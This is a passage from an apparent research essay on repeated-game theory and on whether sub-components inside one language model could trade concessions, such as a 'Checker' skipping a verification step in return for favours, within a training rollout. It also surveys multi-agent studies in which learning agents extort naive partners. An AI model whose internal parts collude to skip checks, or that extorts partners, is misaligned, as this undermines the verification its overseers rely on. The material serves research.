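When *r* is 0.01, *h* can be at most about 0.0099, so rollouts must average at least about 101 rounds, well below the 160 needed with a fixed length. The average can be lower because some rollouts run far longer, and by their late rounds even a player with a terrible start has probably had a fresh draw.

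But *h* isn't constant in a language model. *Self-Credit* (2026), a paper on training agents, describes the usual arrangement, in which the model ends the run by giving a final answer. The model is very unlikely to stop in the middle of a line of algebra and quite likely to stop just after stating a result. The Brake also affects when the run ends, whereas traders in the trading models have no influence over when trading ends.

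A falling chance of continuing can destroy cooperation even without a last round. Benoît and Krishna give an example in which two players get 2 each if both cooperate and nothing if neither does. A lone defector gets *x* and the other player loses 3. The chance of another round starts near 1 and declines towards 1/2. If *x* is 4, the players can cooperate when the decline is slow enough, but if *x* is 5, they never cooperate, however slow the decline.

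The difference comes from the distant future, when the chance of continuing is about 1/2. Later cooperation is then worth 2 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2, which can offset a gain of 2 from defecting but not a gain of 3. Cooperation is therefore bound to fail eventually when *x* is 5, and players who foresee this have no reason to start cooperating.

Agents with no planned end would come closer to the endless case. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026) relays a Wired report that OpenAI was testing a mode in which its Codex agent creates follow-up tasks for itself and works until someone puts it "to sleep". But the agent would do this across sessions, so its work wouldn't necessarily be a single rollout.

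### When the last round is known

Developers often set a hard limit on the length of a run. In *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on faster agent training, a run may take up to 300 turns, but it ends once the model has generated 16,384 tokens or filled its 131,072-token context. A model that generated the maximum of 1,024 tokens every turn would reach the generation limit after 16 turns.

Skrzypacz and Toikka show that, with a fixed number of rounds, no mechanism can be efficient, incentive compatible, and both voluntary and balanced in every round. The accounts must already balance by the last round, so that round is a single deal with no future, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to it. The figures for *N* therefore hold only if an outsider finances the deficits along the way or something holds the players to an agreement they made at the start. Frozen weights could enforce such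 an agreement, but only if training had already given the components the right behaviour.

Cooperation without private information also tends to break down when the players know which round is last. Each of the two partners from the discussion of monitoring gains 1 by shirking, whatever the other does, but they get nothing if both shirk. In the last round, both shirk. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can change that, so they shirk then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

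But Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that many games are exceptions to this. The one-shot game must have a better and a worse equilibrium for each player, which is a weak condition. A long enough finite game then has equilibria whose average payoffs come close to any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what they could secure alone.

The reason is easier to see if the partners have a third option, walking out. If both walk out, they lose 2 each, and if only one does, they lose 3 each. Walking out together is now an equilibrium, because a partner who stayed behind would lose 3 instead of 2. The partners can plan to work in every round except the last and shirk in the last, but both walk out in the last round if anyone shirked earlier. A partner who shirks early gains 1 but then loses at least 2. Smith (1995) explains in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions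 for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem* that the threatened ending needs only a fixed number of rounds. Its effect on the average payoff therefore fades as the game gets longer.

Smith also found the exact condition, which is that at least some players have two equilibrium payoffs and threats against them can be used to create threats against all the others. In a three-player example, only the third player can be threatened at first. The second can be threatened in games of at least five rounds, and the first in games of at least 19. A player who can never be threatened in this way gets the one-shot payoff in every equilibrium, however long the game lasts.

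For the Brake and the Checker, this would require two self-sustaining ways of finishing a rollout, one worse than the other for each of them. Nobody has looked for such a pair. These theorems also assume that players see each other's past moves and have no private values, so they don't remove the obstacle to efficient trade in the last round.

Cooperation may be less likely to unravel when players are imperfect. Benoît and Krishna discuss a result of Roy Radner's in which players accept an average payoff slightly below the best available. A player who passes up a gain of 1 in the last of 160 rounds lowers their average by only 1/160. Training might never correct so small a loss, so a component could keep cooperating to the end.

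### When do the payoffs arrive?

A component's payoff can only be a training signal, since nobody rewards the parts of a finished model while a user runs it. Even during training, the weights normally stay fixed until a rollout is over, so the Brake receives no payoff at token 3,000. But the training method may later score that step separately, which would give the step something like a payoff of its own.

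Ordinary pre-training scores the model's prediction of every token. But the text comes from a fixed collection, so the model's predictions don't affect which tokens come next, and it has no earlier outputs of its own to respond to.

On-policy distillation applies per-token scores to text that the model writes. In *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026), a student model writes up to 512 tokens, and a frozen teacher model then judges the student's 16 likeliest candidates at each position. The version in *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) uses a teacher that has access to a reference answer. The reward for a token is

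log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the teacher gives the token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the reward is about 0.69. The student receives this reward whether or not its final answer is right.

In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, each token is credited only with its own reward, even though the rollout looks like it has thousands of rewarded rounds. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the training signal doesn't pass back through the sampling of tokens. A step therefore gets no credit for writing something that helps a later step, so the effective discount factor is zero for effects that pass through the text.

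The cache is different because later predictions depend on the keys and values from earlier tokens, so training on a later score also adjusts the computation that produced them. A low layer can learn to produce vectors that are useful to a higher one. But in a standard transformer, a higher layer can pass information back to a lower one only through the text, and these methods give no credit for producing that text.

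Reinforcement learning on final answers has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. According to *How Much, Then Where* (2026), agent training almost always relies on one outcome at the end. *Self-Credit* uses a binary reward of this kind. With such a reward, a choice at token 3,000 gets credit for its effects at token 9,000, including effects that pass through the text. But the rollout gets only one reward, so it is one long game with many moves, like a 40-move game of chess, rather than many games.

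Some methods fall in between. *TRACE* (2026) supplements the final result with feedback on each turn, so an agent can learn from useful progress in a failed run. This is closer to the payoffs of a repeated game, if it makes sense to treat each turn as a round.

Whether a rollout can contain several rounds depends on whether its final reward is a sum, not on when that reward arrives. With equal weights, Skrzypacz and Toikka's sum is the same whether the reward for each round comes immediately or all the rewards come at the end. If a model answers ten questions in one rollout and earns a point for each, the rollout can contain ten rounds, even though the model gets its score only once.

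### Many tasks in one run

The strongest example of a rollout with real rounds is an agent working through many separate tasks. The agent's run alternates between the model's own text and tool results, and we can treat it as one rollout as long as its context carries over from turn to turn.

Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of how training assigns credit, gives these typical sizes:

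| Kind of run | Tokens | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Easy school mathematics | about 500 | 1 |
| Hard competition mathematics | 10,000 to over 30,000 | 1 |
| Agent tasks | 100,000 to over 500,000 | 10 to over 100 |

In one software-engineering set-up that Zhang cites, runs averaged 131,000 tokens but only 64 turns. Much of an agent's context can be material it reads, so the model's own output may be much shorter. In *Interlock*, Hao, He and colleagues (2026) trained two models on agent runs that each had completed successfully. These runs averaged about 17,000 tokens of the model's own reasoning, replies and tool calls.

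Many runs are much shorter. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) counted 859,176 agent runs, of which 17% had a single turn and about two-thirds had 20 or fewer. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed up to 100 million tokens per run in a simulated cyberattack. It measures progress in steps along a chain, and the model GLM-5.2 stalled after about step 11. Runs of that size may also exceed the context window, which breaks the internal record.

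The number of turns is a poor measure of the number of rounds because it depends on the agent's design. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved the same robot task in two ways. It needed 17 calls and 816,000 tokens when it called tools one movement at a time, but only six calls and 156,000 tokens when it could write code that combined several actions. Packaging the work differently cut the number of calls by about two-thirds, but that alone didn't cut the occasions for bargaining by the same proportion.

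Each separate task is a more natural choice of round. Suppose an agent processes 25 unrelated invoices and earns a point for each one it gets right. With each invoice, the Checker learns anew how doubtful the entry is. If the effort a check takes also varies independently, both players get a new draw for each invoice, and two invoices would be enough to meet the fixed-length condition.

This is also the best setting for linked decisions, in which each player may claim each level of importance only a set number of times. With five equally likely levels, a player who is as honest as the quota permits would have to misreport about four of the 25 invoices, or 16%. Something in the network would also have to count how many times each player has claimed each level.

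The parts of a real agent task are rarely so separate. Hao and colleagues built their tasks around the links between parts. A correct flight booking can leave a schedule and a budget out of date, and an early finding can constrain work many turns later. These links make information more persistent, because if the Checker doubts an early figure, it also has reason to doubt everything that depends on that figure.

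Links between payoffs are a bigger problem. Hao and colleagues accept a run for training only if it meets every mandatory requirement. Suppose a run has ten parts, and a check would raise the chance of getting one part right from 80% to 95%. If each part is scored separately for one point, the check adds 0.15 points on average, whatever happens in the other parts. If the run counts only when all ten parts are right, and the other nine each have a 95% chance, the check raises the run's chance of success by about nine percentage points. If another part has already failed beyond repair, the check adds nothing. A Brake that gave way in the second part then can't benefit in return in the ninth, even though the run has thousands of tokens left.

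## Has history-dependent cooperation within one episode been observed?

Researchers have observed history-dependent cooperation within one episode between separate agents, but nobody seems to have observed it between components of one model. The agents usually play the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the two partners' choice, with cooperating in place of working and defecting in place of shirking.

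### Learning to read a partner

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, trained agents on games in which each player got 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector got 2 and the other player lost 1. "Naive" agents saw only the current game, and training updated their weights between games. "Learning-aware" agents saw a whole series of games and kept the same weights throughout, so they could learn how their conduct in one game changed a naive partner's play in the next.

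The learning-aware agents learned to extort the naive ones, meaning they made cooperation worthwhile for the partner but kept most of the gains. When two extorters then trained against each other, they became cooperative. Learning-aware agents also learned to cooperate with each other in groups that included naive agents, without being told which kind of partner they faced. Without naive agents in the group, they ended up defecting.

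The method also worked in CleanUp-lite, a game in which two players pick apples that grow faster if someone cleans a river. Learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more fairly than agents trained by older methods and less often used their power to freeze each other.

A naive agent's weights change during the series, which can't happen to a component during a rollout. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that played single games of 100 rounds, with weights fixed within each game. Each agent was a small recurrent network, which carries a running state from round to round. It played half its training games against another learning agent and half against a simple opponent with randomly chosen habits, such as cooperating 80% of the time after mutual cooperation. It had to work out from the moves what sort of opponent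 it faced.

Under two different training methods, the learning agents converged to cooperation with each other. Weis and colleagues then changed the training in two ways, and each change led to mutual defection:

- They told the agents at the start of each game who the opponent was.
- They removed the simple opponents.

Cooperation therefore seems to have depended on the agents needing to learn about their partners during the game. The most direct evidence of history dependence comes from a separate test, in which an agent trained only against simple opponents faced several fixed strategies. It settled on a good reply to each one within a single game, and it could have identified the strategy only from the moves so far.

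That flexibility also made the agent exploitable. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of it learned to extort it, and two extorters trained together moved toward cooperation, as in the earlier work. Under one of the two training methods, however, some of these pairs later returned to defection.

### Reciprocity, disposition or copying?

Language models can also respond to a partner's past behavior, but some follow a fixed disposition instead. Most of the experiments start each round with a new prompt that lists the earlier moves, so the model gets the record as text but loses its own earlier reasoning.

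Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested older models in ten-round games. GPT-4 began by cooperating, but if its partner defected once, it never cooperated again, even when the partner cooperated in every later round. In another game, the players score only if they choose the same option, but they prefer different ones. GPT-4's partner alternated between the two options. GPT-4 could predict the partner's next move from the fifth round, but it did not act on its predictions and kept choosing its own favourite. It began taking turns only when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing.

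Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 more recent models and calculated how often each one cooperated after its partner had cooperated or defected:

| Model | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
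| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

The first three appear to reciprocate, while GPT-5 Nano defects almost regardless of what its partner does. Some models also adjusted their play for the end of the game. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, but Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round.

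These figures are suggestive but imprecise, because the frontier models played each game only once against each opponent and Affonso pooled the results across opponents. Some opponents copied the model's previous move, so a model that kept repeating the same move would appear to reciprocate.

Changing the record of past moves is a better test of history dependence than correlating moves. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that switched the opponent's strategy mid-game. The models changed their strategies in response, but adapted less well than people did.

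In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the players could see. Seeing more rounds reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it could see two rounds, but 20.6% when it could see 80.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the cause was the length of the record or its content. They kept 80 rounds of a trust game visible and replaced all but the latest two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose substantially in all five models. But a model that just repeated the most common move in its prompt would also have cooperated more.

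Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, give reason to take this possibility seriously. When they renamed the options "Circle" and "Square" and showed Llama-3-8B a history in which both players had repeated one of them, the model gave that option a probability of 85% to 93%. Three larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves when the options were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", but did so only 36% to 52% of the time under the neutral names.

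Even so, the larger models switched to defecting when they played Llama-3-8B, which nearly always defects under the usual names, so they weren't simply following a fixed disposition or repeating their own earlier moves. They may have been copying their partner's last move, but that is tit-for-tat, the best-known reciprocal strategy.

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, examined how a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model uses a record within a single chain of thought. After each sentence, they measured which type of opponent the model rated most likely and whether the model would defect. The model's estimate of the opponent's type usually settled before its choice did. At the median, the estimate settled 29% of the way through the reasoning against an opponent that always defected, and 88% of the way through against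 tit-for-tat. The choice settled at 98%.

Tit-for-tat was hard to recognise because, after several rounds of mutual defection, it looks the same as an opponent that always defects. The model identified it correctly only about half the time. In 94.6% of the rounds where its final identification was wrong, the model had reached the right one earlier and then abandoned it. Reasoning lowered the probability of the best move against tit-for-tat from 71% to 35%. A Checker that reciprocates might therefore look like one that never gives way.

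### What the games provide for free

Weis and colleagues' results show that a strategy can depend on history even when the weights are frozen. The weights contain a rule for responding to a partner, and the partner's moves arrive as input during the game. In principle, a component could follow such a rule within one rollout.

But the games make this much easier than it would be for the Brake and the Checker. They record every move, show it to both players and label who made it, which meets three of the four tests of a history. Training only has to produce the fourth, conduct that depends on what the other player did. The players also have separate rewards, while ordinary training gives components a common loss. A recurrent network can feed its whole running state into the next step, whereas a standard transformer's cache carries information only from lower layers to higher ones.

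The payoffs in these games are also public, so the games test whether players can sustain cooperation, but not whether repetition can get players to reveal what a deal is worth to them.

### Modules with rewards of their own

Some researchers have built single agents out of parts with different rewards. *Separation of Concerns in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proposes splitting a single agent's task among several agents, each with its own reward function, and looks for conditions under which they can all learn stably. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that must keep several variables in balance, as an animal does with food and water. They gave each variable its own module, which learned from its own reward and suggested actions to a shared decision process. This agent needed less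 experience to learn than a single network with one combined reward, and coped better with unfamiliar disturbances.

Both designs give the modules separate rewards, but neither study set out to test whether one module reciprocates another's concessions. Such a test would also need a shared memory that records the concessions. Nobody appears to have combined separate rewards with such a memory, although relevant work could easily exist under another name.

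The engineering looks feasible. *LRAgent* (2026) describes several agents that run on one language model, each with its own adapter (a small set of added weights). The agents can share a key-value cache because the system splits the stored values into a part from the base model and a much smaller part that depends on the adapter.

### A proposed test for components

A proposed experiment would train two modules with partly opposed rewards inside one language model, then change the stored record of one module's concession to see whether the other module's later behavior changes.

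An experiment could add two adapters to a frozen model, a Brake in the middle layers and a Checker in the late layers. Each rollout presents a series of unrelated problems and has a 5% chance of ending after each one, so the last problem can't be predicted. On odd-numbered problems, the Brake can let the model check its answer. On even-numbered problems, the Checker can let the model skip a check. A module that allows this loses 1 point, and the other module gains 3. A module always scores better on the current problem by not allowing it, but if both modules allow it on their turns, each gains a net 2 points over every two problems.

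Each adapter would learn only from its own module's points, and the training would have to credit each choice with its effects on later problems. Weis and colleagues' controls suggest pairing the module with a partner that follows a fixed rule in half the rollouts, so that reading the record helps the module earn points.

After training, researchers could take a rollout in which the Brake gives way and the model checks. They would run it again with the Brake's output set to its usual value for holding firm, but force the model to write the same words, as if something had overruled the Brake. The two runs would then have the same text but different cache entries. The researchers would copy the second run's entries for that decision into the first run, recompute everything after them with the text unchanged, and measure how often the Checker gives way on the next problem. This experiment would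 change the trace of what one component did, whereas earlier cache-patching experiments changed what a whole model had stored.

The Checker reciprocates by skipping a check. A model that repeated its last action would check again, so copying can't be mistaken for reciprocity here.

The patch alone can't distinguish reciprocity from a reflex, since both make the Checker respond to the record. That takes the comparison suggested earlier for deterrence, a second training run without the Checker's response, to see whether the Brake then gives way less often. With made-up percentages, the possible results are:

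| Interpretation | Checker gives way after the Brake gave way | Checker gives way after the Brake was overruled | Brake's concessions when trained without the Checker's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | 70% | 40% | Fewer |
| Fixed reflex | 70% | 40% | Unchanged |
| No dependence | 40% | 40% | Unchanged |

Two controls would make the results easier to interpret. The first alters the same cache entries by the same amount in an unrelated direction. If the Checker responds just as strongly, it is reacting to any disturbance, which would also count as a reflex. The second trains a probe to read the Brake's choice from the patched entries. If the Checker doesn't respond and the probe also fails, the record may not have survived. If the probe succeeds but the Checker still doesn't respond, the Checker has access to the record but doesn't use it.

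The patch tests only whether the Checker, in the higher layers, responds to the Brake. In a standard transformer, researchers could test whether the Brake responds to the Checker only by changing the text, for instance by adding a sentence about whether the Checker gave way or was overruled.

Finding reciprocity would show that one network can contain components that cooperate in response to each other's earlier cooperation within a rollout. It wouldn't show that ordinary models contain such components, because the researchers would have supplied the separate rewards. To run the same patch on an ordinary reasoning model, researchers would first need to find two components that regularly have opposing effects on a decision, such as whether to check.
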